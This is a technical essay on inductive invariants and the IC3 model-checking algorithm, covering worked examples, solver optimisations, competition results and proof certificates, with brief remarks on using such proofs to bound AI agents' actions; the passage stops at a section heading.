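# Inductive invariants at scale: hardware model checking, verified kernels and what they show about AI agents

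## States, transitions and inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a property that holds when a system starts and that every possible step preserves, so it holds after any number of steps. Chip designers use inductive invariants to prove that a circuit can never enter a forbidden state. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel used them in proving that its code does what they specified, and some proposals for provably safe AI would use similar proofs to limit what an AI agent can do. Inductive proofs are attractive in each case because they cover every possible run of the system, while testing covers only the inputs tried.

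### States and steps

A state variable is one stored quantity of a system, such as a bit in a hardware register. The number of state variables is the system's dimension. A state assigns a value to every state variable, and the state space is the set of all possible states, so n bits give 2^n states. The transition relation, T, specifies exactly which states can follow which. A state can have many successors because the next state usually depends on outside inputs as well as the stored values.

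A reachable state is one that the system can get to from an initial state. *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the reachable states are the smallest set that contains the initial states and every successor of each of its members. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, give the example of a circuit in which three one-bit registers form a ring and a single 1 travels round it. From the initial state (1,0,0), the circuit visits only (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) before returning to (1,0,0), so the other five of its eight possible states are unreachable.

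A safety property is a statement that no reachable state is bad. In the ring, "exactly one register holds a 1" is a true safety property, while "the third register never holds a 1" is a false one, as the error trace (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) shows. Safety properties are part of the specification, the formal statement of what the system must do, which a proof takes as given. An invariant is a property that is true in every reachable state. Lamport argues in *The "Hoare Logic" of CSP, and All That* that the many methods for proving safety properties of programs all work by proving that some assertion is invariant.

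An inductive invariant has to meet a stricter standard. Let Init describe the initial states, and let Inv' stand for the formula Inv applied to the values after a step. With ⇒ for "implies" and ∧ for "and", the two conditions are:

Init ⇒ Inv

Inv ∧ T ⇒ Inv'

The two conditions are usually called initiation and consecution. Consecution is harder to satisfy because it applies to every state that satisfies Inv, even if the system can never reach that state. To prove a safety property P, we also need the invariant to imply P (Inv ⇒ P).

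### A counter that never shows 7

A 64-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, wrapping round to 0 when it overflows. The safety property that the counter never shows 7 is true but not inductive, because 5 satisfies the property and the next value after 5 is 7.

The state 5 is a counterexample to induction, which is a state that satisfies a property but has a successor that violates it. It does not reveal a bug, because the counter never shows 5 either. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIll* that every counterexample to induction for a true property must be unreachable, because otherwise the system could reach it, take one more step and break the property. The consecution condition contains no information about reachability beyond the property itself, and "not 7" rules out only one state.

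We can fix this by strengthening the property to "the counter is even". Zero is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, including when the counter wraps, because 2^64 is even. The statement is therefore inductive, and it implies the original property because 7 is odd. We could instead exclude states one at a time, starting with 5, but then we would have to exclude 3 because it leads to 5, then 1, then the largest 64-bit number, and so on backwards until we had excluded all 2^63 odd numbers. The statement "the counter is even" only requires the lowest bit to be 0, yet it separates the states the counter may occupy from the rest of the 2^64. The same statement would work for a counter of 6,400 bits.

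The invariant in this example describes the reachable states exactly, which is more than a proof requires. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) describes an inductive invariant as an over-approximation of the reachable states. It can include any number of unreachable states, provided that none of them is bad and no step leads out of the set. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives an example program in which x and y both start at 1, and each step adds 1 to x and the old value of x to y. The property y ≥ 1 fails consecution at x = −1, y = 1, where the next value of y is 0. Adding x ≥ 0 makes the invariant inductive. It then includes every pair with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, although the program reaches only (1,1), (2,2), (3,4), (4,7) and so on.

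Bradley then alters the program so that each step sets both variables to x + y. Now x ≥ 0 is not inductive by itself, and neither is y ≥ 1, but the two together are. Facts can depend on each other this way in real designs too, so a search that tests one fact at a time may reject both parts of a correct answer.

### Checking an invariant and finding one

Once someone has written down a candidate invariant, a program can check it. The standard tool is a SAT solver, which takes a formula over Boolean variables and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. An SMT solver does the same for formulas with arithmetic and arrays, such as those in Bradley's example. The solver searches for an initial state that fails Inv, and for a state that satisfies Inv but has a successor that fails it. If it shows that neither exists, the invariant is proved. A violation of the second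 kind is called a counterexample to induction.

For the even counter, the second query searches for a number whose lowest bit is 0 before the step and 1 after it. Adding 2 never changes the lowest bit, so the contradiction is immediate and doesn't depend on the other 63 bits. More generally, the query contains two copies of the state variables, one for before the step and one for after, however long the system will run. A check can still be hard, because satisfiability is NP-complete and some formulas are too hard for every solver. But in *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis describe the growth in solvers' power on practical problems as "phenomenal".

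Finding the invariant requires a search, and the conditions don't show where to look. Invariants are commonly built from clauses, each an "or" of Boolean variables and their negations. With 64 variables, each of which can appear plainly, appear negated or be left out, there are 3^64 possible clauses, roughly 3 × 10^30, and an invariant may need an "and" of many of them. Every true safety property has an inductive invariant, because the set of reachable states meets both conditions, but a list of those states may be far too long to store. The search is therefore for a formula short enough to write down and check.

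Even for a small design, a proof can depend on finding the right invariant. *Advanced State Space Tunneling*, by Hernandez, Seligman and colleagues, describes two 16-bit counters, one counting up from zero and the other down from its maximum. The property to prove is that the first rises and the second falls at each step until the first is full. A commercial verification tool ran for about 45 minutes and reached a depth of 2,441,956 cycles without finding a proof. The counters have only 65,536 reachable combinations, so the search had gone far past the point where the design starts to repeat. The missing fact was that each counter is always the bitwise complement of the other, which rules out states where the second counter reaches zero early and wraps upward. With that one line added, the proof finished in seconds.

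Checking an invariant is separate from finding it, so the validity of the proof doesn't depend on whether the invariant came from an engineer, an algorithm or a guess. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) asked language models to propose supporting facts for 109 hardware verification tasks. A symbolic checker discarded the proposals that did not parse, were not inductive or did not help prove the property. For 90% of the tasks, at least one way of prompting the models led to an inductive argument that passed the check. Model checkers are programs that decide automatically whether a system meets its specification, and many of them output a certificate, either an invariant or an error trace, that a separate program can verify.

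### Runs of any length

Checking the initial states and single steps is enough to prove that Inv holds throughout a run of any length. The initial state of a run satisfies Inv, by initiation. If the state after n steps satisfies Inv, then by consecution so does the state after n + 1. No run can leave the set of states satisfying Inv, because there is no first step at which it could.

Consecution covers every transition that T allows, under every input, so it also doesn't matter who or what chooses the steps. The proof holds for random inputs, for a hostile user and for an AI agent that plans thousands of actions ahead, as long as each action is a transition in T. It doesn't cover actions outside T, so the quality of the guarantee depends on the model. Emerson and colleagues write that exact finite-state models of hardware are relatively straightforward to generate from the design. Software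 is harder to model, they write, because someone must first fix the meaning of the programming language, and they knew of no way to model hardware and software together in the same detail. Part of the remedy is refinement, which means proving that a more abstract specification allows everything the implementation does. Even then, the proof applies only to the description of the implementation it starts from.

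### State explosion and the symbolic methods

In the 1960s and 1970s, before tools could find proofs of this kind, researchers constructed them by hand for programs. Emerson and colleagues recall that even a short program might require a long proof. In 1981, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis independently in France published the work that founded model checking. It replaced the handwritten proof with an automatic search through the states.

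The early programs listed states one by one, so they ran into the state-explosion problem, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables or concurrent components. An n-bit counter has 2^n states, and n processes with m states each may have m^n. Emerson and colleagues say that listing may suffice for systems with about a million states. A circuit with twenty more bits can have a million times as many. They also say that the problem is unavoidable in the worst case, given a standard assumption of complexity theory, so progress has come from working on particular types of system that are common in practice.

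The first large advance was to store a formula for a set of states instead of listing them. Kenneth McMillan realised that a program could do this in 1987, when he was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) worked the idea out with binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order and merges branches that would continue identically. The set of even 64-bit numbers, for example, needs only one test, of the last bit. The program starts with the set of initial states and adds successors until the set stops growing. The final set is the smallest possible inductive invariant.

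Burch and colleagues tried the method on a family of simple processor pipelines with four registers, varying the register width from 1 to 12 bits. At 12 bits there were about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states, while methods that list states had handled at most 10^8. The diagram for the transition relation grew only in proportion to the register width. They attributed this to grouping the variables for each bit position together in the order, so that only a fixed number of signals, such as the carry in an addition, pass from one group to the next. They warned that a multiply instruction would prevent this linear growth, because multiplication passes increasing amounts of information between positions. The diagram for the middle output bit of a multiplier grows exponentially with width whatever the order of the variables, so adding this one operation could make the method useless.

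SAT solvers offered an alternative to the diagrams. Bounded model checking asks a solver for an error within the first k steps, and it is very good at finding bugs. Emerson and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 latches, or one-bit storage elements, in which it found a bug 37 steps deep in 69 seconds. If the solver finds no error, however, one could still occur at step k + 1. Sheeran and colleagues combined bounded model checking with induction in a method that became known as k-induction, which assumes that the property holds for k states in a row and tries to prove that it holds in the next. This proves some properties that ordinary induction cannot, and most of the examples they had tried needed only a small k. The method would be hopeless for the counter that never shows 7, because the chain of odd numbers leading up to 7 is so long that k would have to be 2^63.

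Another approach, interpolation, extracts over-approximations of the reachable states from the solver's proofs that an error cannot be reached within some number of steps. For systems of Boolean variables, it always finds an inductive invariant eventually if the property is true, though *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes that the conditions for this guarantee typically don't hold when the state space is infinite. In *Checking Safety by Inductive Generalization of Counterexamples to Induction*, Bradley and Manna returned to using small facts, turning each counterexample into a clause that excludes it along with many other states. Their work led to IC3, the algorithm behind much of today's hardware model checking.

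### Structure

The number of states is evidently a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. A counter with 2^64 states has a one-bit invariant, while a commercial tool stalled on two 16-bit counters until an engineer supplied the missing line. Burch and colleagues attributed their success to the "regular structure" of systems with many components. An example from Su and colleagues shows why that phrase needs a more exact meaning.

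Their circuit adds three numbers in two different orders, and the property is that the two results agree. The intermediate sums sit in four registers of W bits each, and the invariant that proves the property is r1 + r2 = r3 + r4. This is one short line in arithmetic. Describing the same set of states with clauses over individual bits, without auxiliary variables, takes a number of clauses that grows at least as fast as 2^W, because each bit of a sum depends on the carries from all the bits below it.

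Structure here means regularity that lets a short formula, in a stated language, serve as an inductive invariant that a program can check with a feasible amount of computation. The definition does not require that anyone know how to find the formula, so a system may well have structure that no current tool discovers.

This raises the questions of whether a system's structure, rather than its number of state variables, determines whether anyone can prove it safe in this way, and whether the environments where AI agents act have comparable structure. An agent's environment is everything its actions can change, which may include files, permissions, networks, remote services, people and physical objects. The counter's transition relation is "add 2", but it is not obvious that anyone could write one down for a remote service or a person.

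## How IC3 builds an invariant for a circuit

The IC3 algorithm builds an inductive invariant one clause at a time. It uses a SAT solver to find counterexamples to induction and to test each clause that might exclude them. *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced the algorithm and expanded its name as "Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness". *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability* (Een, Mishchenko and Brayton) then presented a simpler and faster version called property directed reachability, or PDR. Researchers now use the two names interchangeably.

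IC3 grew out of Bradley and Manna's method of excluding each counterexample with a clause. The clause has to be true initially, and every step from a state that satisfies the property and the clauses found so far has to preserve it. Such clauses are often easy to find. In one run that Bradley and Manna log, the method proved a circuit with 170 latches safe in 11 seconds with fewer than 140 clauses. The clauses they print have two to six literals (variables or their negations). But some unreachable states can't be excluded by any such clause. The method then had to exclude only that state and go on to its predecessors, which in bad cases meant listing states one at a time.

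Bradley's solution was to accept clauses that hold for a limited number of steps. Every unreachable state has a clause that excludes it for any given number of steps, even if that clause is only the state's negation. Clauses found later often make it possible to prove that an earlier one holds permanently.

### Frames

IC3 keeps a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, called frames. The frame Fᵢ describes a set that contains every state reachable in i steps or fewer, usually along with many unreachable states. F₀ describes exactly the initial states, and each later frame consists of the property P and an "and" of clauses. Four conditions hold throughout the run:

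F₀ = Init

Fᵢ ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁

Fᵢ ⇒ P

Fᵢ ∧ T ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁'

The second condition means that each frame includes every state in the one before it. Among the frames after F₀, this holds because every clause in a later frame also appears in the earlier ones. By the fourth condition, one step from any state in a frame leads to a state in the next frame. Together with the third condition, this implies that a state in Fᵢ is at least k − i + 1 steps away from violating P.

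If two neighbouring frames, Fᵢ and Fᵢ₊₁, contain the same clauses, the fourth condition becomes Fᵢ ∧ T ⇒ Fᵢ', which is consecution. Initiation follows from the first two conditions, and the third is that Fᵢ implies P. So Fᵢ is an inductive invariant that proves the property, and IC3 can stop. IC3 only has to compare the two frames' clauses to detect that they match.

The run must end, because each frame contains more states than the one before it until two frames are equal. For n state variables, this gives a limit of about 2^n frames, though Een and colleagues remark that a bound this large doesn't explain why the algorithm works well. Real runs use far fewer frames: for the true properties that Bradley lists as provable by IC3 and at most two other competition entries, the final k was between 6 and 119.

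### Proof obligations and relative induction

In each round, IC3 uses the solver to look for a state s in Fₖ that has a successor violating P. If there is one, then either s is reachable and the property is false, or Fₖ is too loose and needs another clause. A proof obligation (s, i) means that IC3 must either block the state s, which is to exclude it from the frame Fᵢ, or find an error trace through it.

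To block s in Fᵢ, IC3 checks whether the clause ¬s is inductive relative to Fᵢ₋₁. In general, a clause c is inductive relative to a formula F if both of these hold:

Init ⇒ c

F ∧ c ∧ T ⇒ c'

For c = ¬s, the second condition means that no state in Fᵢ₋₁, except possibly s itself, leads to s. If both conditions hold, the system can't reach s in i steps or fewer, so IC3 can add a clause excluding s to F₁, …, Fᵢ. If the second fails, the solver returns a state t in Fᵢ₋₁ that leads to s, and IC3 adds the obligation (t, i − 1). IC3 may repeat this step back through several frames. If it reaches an initial state, the chain of states is an error trace.

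The proof that the system can't get to s assumes that the system is not already in s. Een and colleagues justify this seemingly circular assumption by induction over the first i steps. The system doesn't start in s, and because the earlier frames are tighter than Fᵢ₋₁, the same check covers every step before the last. The assumption makes a clause more likely to pass, but it isn't essential. Their program solved 723 problems from a 2010 competition with it and 704 without it.

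In outline, the algorithm is as follows.

```
prove(Init, T, P):
    if P can fail within one step of Init: return UNSAFE
    F[0] = Init;  F[1] = P;  k = 1
    repeat:
        while some state s in F[k] has a successor violating P:
            if not block(s, k): return UNSAFE
        k = k + 1;  F[k] = P
        for i = 1 to k - 1:
            for each clause c in F[i]:
                if F[i] ∧ T ⇒ c': add c to F[i+1]
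            if F[i] = F[i+1]: return SAFE with invariant F[i]

block(s, i):
    if i = 0: return false
    while some state t in F[i-1], other than s, leads to s:
        if not block(t, i - 1): return false
    c = generalise(¬s, i - 1)
    add c to F[1], ..., F[i]
    return true
```

The inner loop of "prove" pushes clauses forward. A clause learned for i steps may also hold for i + 1, especially once its frame contains more clauses, and pushing is how the frames become identical. Pushing also removes redundant clauses, because a short clause added to a frame makes longer clauses that contain it unnecessary. Een and colleagues call switching off pushing "a disaster" unless some other procedure removes the clauses that the proof doesn't need.

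Full implementations keep the obligations in a queue and take the one with the lowest frame number first. According to Bradley, other orders can make the search loop, and the state in the lowest frame appears to be closest to an initial state, so it is the best place to look for an error trace. After blocking a state in one frame, these implementations try to block it in the next as well. This lets IC3 find errors deeper than its frames. In one 2010 run, it found an error trace of length 92 when k was 57.

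Een and colleagues also dropped the requirement that the last frame satisfy P. Their version starts each round from a state that violates P, so it doesn't need the check on the first line of the pseudocode.

### A three-bit token ring

Take a ring of three one-bit registers, a, b and c, that passes a token. At each step, a takes the old value of c, b takes the old value of a, and c takes the old value of b:

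a' = c, b' = a, c' = b

Exactly one of the bits a, b and c is 1 at the start, so the initial states, written in that order, are 100, 010 and 001. The property P is that a and b are never both 1. Neither the initial states nor their successors violate P, so IC3 begins with F₁ = P.

In round one, IC3 looks for a state in F₁ whose successor has a = b = 1. Because a' = c and b' = a, that state must have a = c = 1, and it must also have b = 0 to satisfy P, so the solver returns 101. The only predecessor of 101 is 011, which is not an initial state, so IC3 can block 101 in F₁.

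The clause ¬s for this state is "a is 0, or b is 1, or c is 0". IC3 tries to shorten it by dropping literals. Without the literal for b, it becomes "not both a and c", which is true in every initial state and remains true after one step. IC3 can't drop either of the remaining literals, because the initial state 100 violates "a is 0" and the initial state 001 violates "c is 0". IC3 adds "not both a and c" to F₁. No state in F₁ now leads to a violation, so IC3 sets k to 2 and starts the frame F₂ = P. It tries to push the new clause into F₂ and fails, because 011 is still in F₁ and leads to 101.

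In round two, the solver returns 101 again, this time as a state in F₂. Its predecessor 011 is in F₁, so IC3 must first block 011 there. The only predecessor of 011 is 110, which is not an initial state, so IC3 can block 011. It shortens the blocking clause to "not both b and c". No state in F₁ now leads to 101, so IC3 can add "not both a and c" to F₂.

IC3 then pushes clauses again. Only a state with a and b both equal to 1 can lead to a state with b and c both equal to 1, and P excludes such states. The clause "not both b and c" therefore moves into F₂, and the two frames are now identical.

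| Stage | Clauses in F₁ | Clauses in F₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | not both a and b | |
| End of round one | not both a and b; not both a and c | not both a and b |
| Round two, before pushing | not both a and b; not both a and c; not both b and c | not both a and b; not both a and c |
| Round two, after pushing | all three | all three |

The invariant is that at most one bit is 1. It allows the state 000, which the ring never reaches. IC3 didn't derive that at least one bit is 1, because the property doesn't depend on it.

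None of the three clauses is inductive by itself. "Not both a and b" relies on "not both a and c", which relies on "not both b and c", which relies on the first. Bradley and Manna's earlier method would have had trouble with the first counterexample. The state 011 satisfies P and leads to 101, so no clause that excludes 101 is both true initially and inductive relative to P alone. IC3 instead accepts "not both a and c" as a fact about the first step, and the third clause later lets it extend that fact to every step.

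### The same ring with a thousand bits

Now let the ring have n bits, x₁ to xₙ, with the property that x₁ and x₂ are never both 1. A state that violates this can only follow one in which xₙ and x₁ are both 1. That state can only follow one in which xₙ₋₁ and xₙ are both 1, and so on round the ring back to x₁ and x₂. One clause for each pair of neighbours is therefore enough, giving n two-literal clauses, including the property.

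For a ring of 1,000 bits, 1,000 clauses are enough to prove the property over a space of 2^1000 states, or about 10^301. About 10^209 of those states satisfy all the clauses, but the ring can reach only 1,000 of them. The invariant can be short because it describes the ring's behavior very loosely. If the property were instead that no two bits anywhere in the ring are ever both 1, an invariant made of clauses over the registers would need a clause for each of the 499,500 pairs. That number still grows only with the square of n.

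Checking the invariant is also easy. To show that a step preserves the clause for x₇ and x₈, the solver needs only the clause for x₆ and x₇, however long the ring is.

The pseudocode above would find the clauses slowly, about one link of the chain per round. An implementation that retries each blocked state in the next frame can follow the whole chain within the first round or two. A real run may also learn clauses that the proof doesn't need, because the solver returns states with values for all 1,000 bits and IC3 has to determine which of them matter.

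### Generalisation

Working out which bits matter is called generalisation, and most of IC3's efficiency comes from it. A clause with k literals is false only when all k are false, so it excludes 1/2^k of all states. Each literal that IC3 drops therefore doubles the number of states excluded. In the ring of 1,000 bits, the negation of a single state has 1,000 literals and excludes only that state, while a clause with two literals excludes a quarter of all states, or 2^998.

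The basic procedure removes one literal from the clause at a time. If the shorter clause still holds in the initial states and is still inductive relative to the frame, the literal stays out. Otherwise IC3 can put it back and try another. If some state prevents the shorter clause from being inductive, Bradley's procedure tests an even shorter clause before putting the literal back. It keeps only the literals that are false in that state, so the new clause excludes that state too.

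Two shortcuts save many of these tests. When a solver shows that a formula has no solution, it can also report which parts of the formula it used. IC3 can then drop the literals the solver didn't use, as long as the clause still holds in the initial states. Een and colleagues added a second shortcut, ternary simulation, which shrinks the state before IC3 tries to block it. They replace one register's value with X, for "unknown", and simulate the circuit for one step. If the X doesn't reach any register that matters to the next obligation, they can ignore the register they changed. In the 1,000-bit ring, this immediately reduces each state to the two bits that matter. On a set of hard industrial problems, their program solved 38 with ternary simulation and 11 without it.

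IC3 spends much of its effort on generalisation. In *Deeply Optimizing the SAT Solver for the IC3 Algorithm*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that an average run on competition problems made about 12,800 queries to block states and about 110,800 to generalise clauses. Each generalisation query took about a millisecond. The clauses averaged 104 literals when IC3 tested whether it could block a state, and fewer than five when it tried to push them forward. Een and colleagues estimated that removing literals takes about 80% of the running time.

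The shortest clause isn't always the best. For example, to prove that the 64-bit counter that adds 2 at each step never shows 7, IC3 has to exclude 5, which is 101 in binary with zeros in front. It can shorten the clause that excludes 5 to "the lowest bit is 0" or to "the third bit is 0", because both are true of the initial state 0 and its successor, 2. The first is the invariant that completes the proof, while the second fails at the next step, when the counter reaches 4. Both clauses have one literal and exclude half of all states, so IC3 can't choose between them by length. If it picks the second, pushing fails and IC3 has to deal with 5 again in the next round.

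*A-IC3* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes over-generalisation, in which IC3 drops so many literals from a clause that the clause can't move to later frames. The opposite mistake, under-generalisation, leaves a clause so long that the solver keeps returning similar states.

Researchers have disagreed about how much effort to put into generalising each clause. Bradley tried a faster, less thorough variant, which proved 28 fewer true properties and found three fewer errors. Een and colleagues, however, tried a procedure more thorough than simple literal removal and found no benefit. Later work has mostly favoured more effort. In *Better generalization in IC3*, Hassan, Bradley and Somenzi (2013) proposed that when a state prevents IC3 from dropping a literal, IC3 should try to block that state too. They called such a state a counterexample to generalisation (CTG).

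In *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3*, Su, Ci and colleagues (2025) extended the CTG method by also trying to block the predecessors of a CTG. Out of 536 problems, standard generalisation solved 398, the CTG method 407 and the extended method 415. A fourth version solved the most, 432, by starting with standard generalisation and using the two methods that need more computation only for states that had proved hard to block. All four versions ran in the same model checker with the same limits on time and memory, so the differences come from generalisation alone.

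### Bounded model checking, k-induction and interpolation

Bounded model checking, k-induction and interpolation all "unroll" the circuit, giving the solver a formula with many copies of the transition relation, one for each step. IC3 never uses more than one copy, and it makes a very large number of small queries instead of a few large ones. Somenzi and Bradley argue in *IC3* that the unrolling methods fail when the number of copies overwhelms the solver.

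To prove the property for a token ring of 1,000 bits, k-induction needs k = 1,000 and has to unroll the circuit all the way round the ring, while IC3 can use facts about pairs of neighbours. Suppose that x₂ and x₃ are both 1 and every other bit is 0. The ring satisfies the property in that state and for the next 998 steps, then violates it when the pair reaches x₁ and x₂. Assuming the property for 999 states in a row is therefore not enough. Assuming it for 1,000 is enough because the ring returns to its starting state after 1,000 steps. The unrolled formula may not be hard to solve for this ring, but the required k can be far too large to use, as it was for the 64-bit counter.

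Bounded model checking would search the same ring to any chosen depth without detecting that it was revisiting states. IC3 is often slower at finding bugs, but Bradley reports that in industry it has found deep ones that other formal techniques miss.

Interpolation is the method closest to IC3, since both build loose descriptions of the states reachable within some number of steps. When a description is too loose, the version of interpolation that TU Graz (2024) teaches in its model-checking lectures adds another step to the unrolling and starts again from the initial states, while IC3 keeps its frames and adds the missing clause.

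Interpolation also has to work with whatever proof the solver produces, while IC3 spends most of its time simplifying each fact before using it. Een and colleagues think this targeted effort explains why their program solved 723 of the 2010 problems when interpolation solved 656. A possible drawback they point out is that IC3 can learn only clauses over the state variables, while interpolation has no such restriction.

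IC3 is easy to run in parallel because it works with small clauses, which several copies can share. Bradley ran up to twelve communicating copies on eight difficult Intel circuits, and every circuit benefited. Some of the gain came from luck, since finding the right clause early can greatly shorten a run, and several runs have more chances to do so. To separate luck from the effect of sharing clauses, Bradley also ran eight copies that did not communicate and took the fastest. The communicating copies were still faster on most of the circuits, and significantly faster on three.

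### What rIC3 adds

*The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes rIC3, an open-source model checker that uses the algorithm and won the bit-level track of the hardware model checking competition in 2024 and 2025. Its IC3 module has only about 1,700 lines of code and follows the outline of the pseudocode above. Most of the additions reduce the computation needed for individual steps or choose between ways of doing them.

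The most important addition is GipSAT, a SAT solver written for IC3's queries. General-purpose solvers are designed for large, hard formulas, but IC3 makes hundreds of thousands of small, easy queries. Because a short clause usually depends on only part of the circuit, GipSAT works out which variables could affect the answer, about 20% of them in most of the test cases, and ignores the rest. It also replaces a data structure that took significant time on such easy queries. IC3 ran 3.61 times as fast on average with GipSAT as with the widely used solver MiniSat.

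rIC3 also includes the extended form of generalisation and the rule for switching between cheap and expensive methods. It isn't clear that a fixed rule is the best way to choose. On 914 more recent problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the switching rule solved 627 and plain CTG generalisation solved 629. They replaced the rule with a small learning algorithm that tries different strategies during the run and favours those whose clauses are short and move forward easily. This version solved 653, compared with 603 for standard generalisation. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) instead uses a language model to improve IC3's heuristics before the run. In either case a poor choice of strategy costs only time, because the solver still tests every clause.

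Some circuits, such as the one in the previous section that adds three numbers in two different orders, have no short invariant made of clauses over their registers. Another addition lets rIC3 also build clauses from internal signals, which are values that the circuit computes on the way from one state to the next. A single internal signal may express a condition that would take many clauses over the registers. But the extra variables enlarge the search. In tests on 840 problems, turning the feature on reduced the number solved from 606 to 564, although rIC3 then solved 12 that no other configuration could.

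Because no configuration is best for every circuit, the competition version runs 16 at once. Eleven use IC3 with different settings, four use bounded model checking and one uses k-induction. The first to finish supplies the answer and a certificate. Su and colleagues checked the results in their tests with a separate program, Certifaiger.

rIC3 converts every design to single bits before it starts, which makes it relatively inefficient on circuits that do much arithmetic. It can't handle designs described with arrays at all, because translating an array into separate bits can make the model explode in size.

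## Which circuits model checkers prove and which defeat them

The Hardware Model Checking Competition, held since 2007, is the best public record of what model checkers can prove. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports the results of the thirteenth edition. rIC3 came first in the bit-level safety track, but the track included dozens of designs that no entrant solved.

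### The 2025 competition

The organisers began with 20,532 benchmarks, each a design with one property to check. They removed 5,412 that every entrant had solved within ten seconds. They also grouped the benchmarks into 12 families by submitter and year, and drew at random from those that remained, with a cap on each family. Without the cap, one submitter could have dominated the results, since one group sent in 8,459 benchmarks that year. The draw produced 330 designs without arrays, which the organisers translated into single bits for the bit-level safety track. The HWMCC (2025) rules gave each tool a 16-core machine to itself, with limits of one hour and 120 GB of memory per benchmark.

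| Entrant | Solved | Error traces | Proofs of safety | Accepted after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rIC3 | 274 | 99 | 175 | 274 |
| rIC3-multi | 271 | 101 | 170 | 266 |
| Supercar | 255 | 97 | 158 | 255 |
| aIC3 | 250 | 81 | 169 | 248 |
| AVY | 245 | 83 | 162 | 226 |
| NCIP | 135 | 58 | 77 | 135 |

*CIll*, by Su and colleagues, reports that 46 of the 330 benchmarks were not solved by any entrant. rIC3 therefore missed only ten benchmarks that another tool solved.

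Its score of 83% is not a success rate for ordinary circuits. Removing the easy benchmarks lowered the score, but a benchmark was kept if even one entrant needed more than ten seconds, so many of those left were not especially hard. The benchmarks also did not all start out as circuits. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *EvolveGen* that a significant part of the standard collections comes from software and protocol verification.

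Progress on this kind of problem has been slow by one measure. The organisers also ran a 2020 version of Superprove, which had won earlier editions, and it solved 255 benchmarks, level with Supercar in third place. Designs with arrays, such as those with large memories, remain much harder, and the best tool in their separate track solved 165 of 310 benchmarks.

Preiner and colleagues left the year of the next competition blank. The conference that hosted the 2025 competition met again in September 2026, but *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) contains no competition report, so the 2025 results appear to be the latest.

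### Certificates

Model checkers are complicated programs, and a bug in one could make it report an unsafe circuit as safe. Since 2024 the organisers of the Hardware Model Checking Competition have accepted an answer in the bit-level safety track only if its certificate passes a separate check. The certificate for an unsafe circuit is an error trace, which a simulator replays. The certificate for a safe circuit is a "witness circuit", which *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues) describes in detail.

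A witness circuit shares some or all of its registers with the original circuit and has a property P' of its own. A SAT solver checks five conditions:

- Every initial state of the original matches an initial state of the witness.
- Every step of the original matches a step of the witness.
- P' implies the original property P.
- P' holds in the initial states of the witness.
- Every step of the witness preserves P'.

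The first two conditions mean that any run of the original circuit that reached a bad state would have a matching run in the witness. By the third condition, that matching run would violate P', which is impossible because the last two conditions make P' an inductive invariant. After a successful IC3 run, the witness can be the original circuit with the invariant as P'. The first two conditions then hold trivially, and the other three are the usual conditions for a safety proof. The more general format also suits tools that use k-induction or simplify the circuit before they start.

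Before the 2024 competition, the organisers tested the entrants on large numbers of generated circuits, and every model checker at first produced some invalid certificates. After the developers had fixed what they could, 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the competition still failed the check. Twenty of these were error traces from Supercar, eight of them for circuits that other tools had proved safe. In 2025, 9 of 992 safety certificates failed, none of them from rIC3. A failed certificate shows only that the tool has not proved its answer, not that the property is false.

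Checking a certificate usually takes little computation. Validating everything that rIC3 produced in 2024 added 34% to its total running time, and more than 80% of all safety certificates were less than twice the size of the circuit. The largest exception was the benchmark "largecounter", which has fewer than 2,000 gates, while Supercar's certificate for it has more than 7 million. Checking that certificate still took less time than finding it, and another method might find a smaller one for the same circuit.

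Anyone relying on these results still has to trust the checker and its SAT solver. Froleyks and colleagues list a fully verified checker as future work.

### Size as a predictor of failure

Cabodi, Loiacono and colleagues point out in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2014* (2016) that checking circuits is PSPACE-complete in general, and so at least as hard as satisfiability. But this worst case doesn't determine how size and difficulty are related in the designs that engineers build.

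Hu and colleagues found that solving time in the 2024 benchmarks correlated strongly with the number of gates, and that small but hard circuits were very rare. They concluded that the difficulty of these benchmarks comes mainly from scale rather than underlying structure. If that were true of circuits in general, it would count against the idea that structure determines whether a proof is possible.

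The evidence is weaker than that because Hu and colleagues measured gates, not state variables. A wide multiplier adds many gates but may add few registers, so gate count is a poor substitute for dimension. Neither they nor the competition's organisers report how many state bits the solved and unsolved benchmarks have, so we can't tell from the results whether dimension predicts failure.

The other reason is that a collection of benchmarks reflects what people chose to submit. Hu and colleagues treat the shortage of small, hard circuits as a gap in the collection and built a generator to fill it. The generator assembles a short computation and compiles it into hardware twice with different settings. For a loop that multiplies and adds, one version might reuse a single multiplier in every clock cycle, while the other has a separate multiplier for each multiplication. The model checker must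 then prove that the two versions always agree. The generator uses the solving time to learn which computations make this proof hard.

Su and colleagues in effect varied the property while holding the size of the design roughly constant when they ran 85 checks on PicoRV32, a small open-source processor. Conventional model checkers settled 47 of them and failed on the other 38, with a limit of five hours per check. The processor had the same registers throughout, apart from any logic each check added, so the number of state variables can't explain most of the difference in results.

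### Three numbers added in two orders

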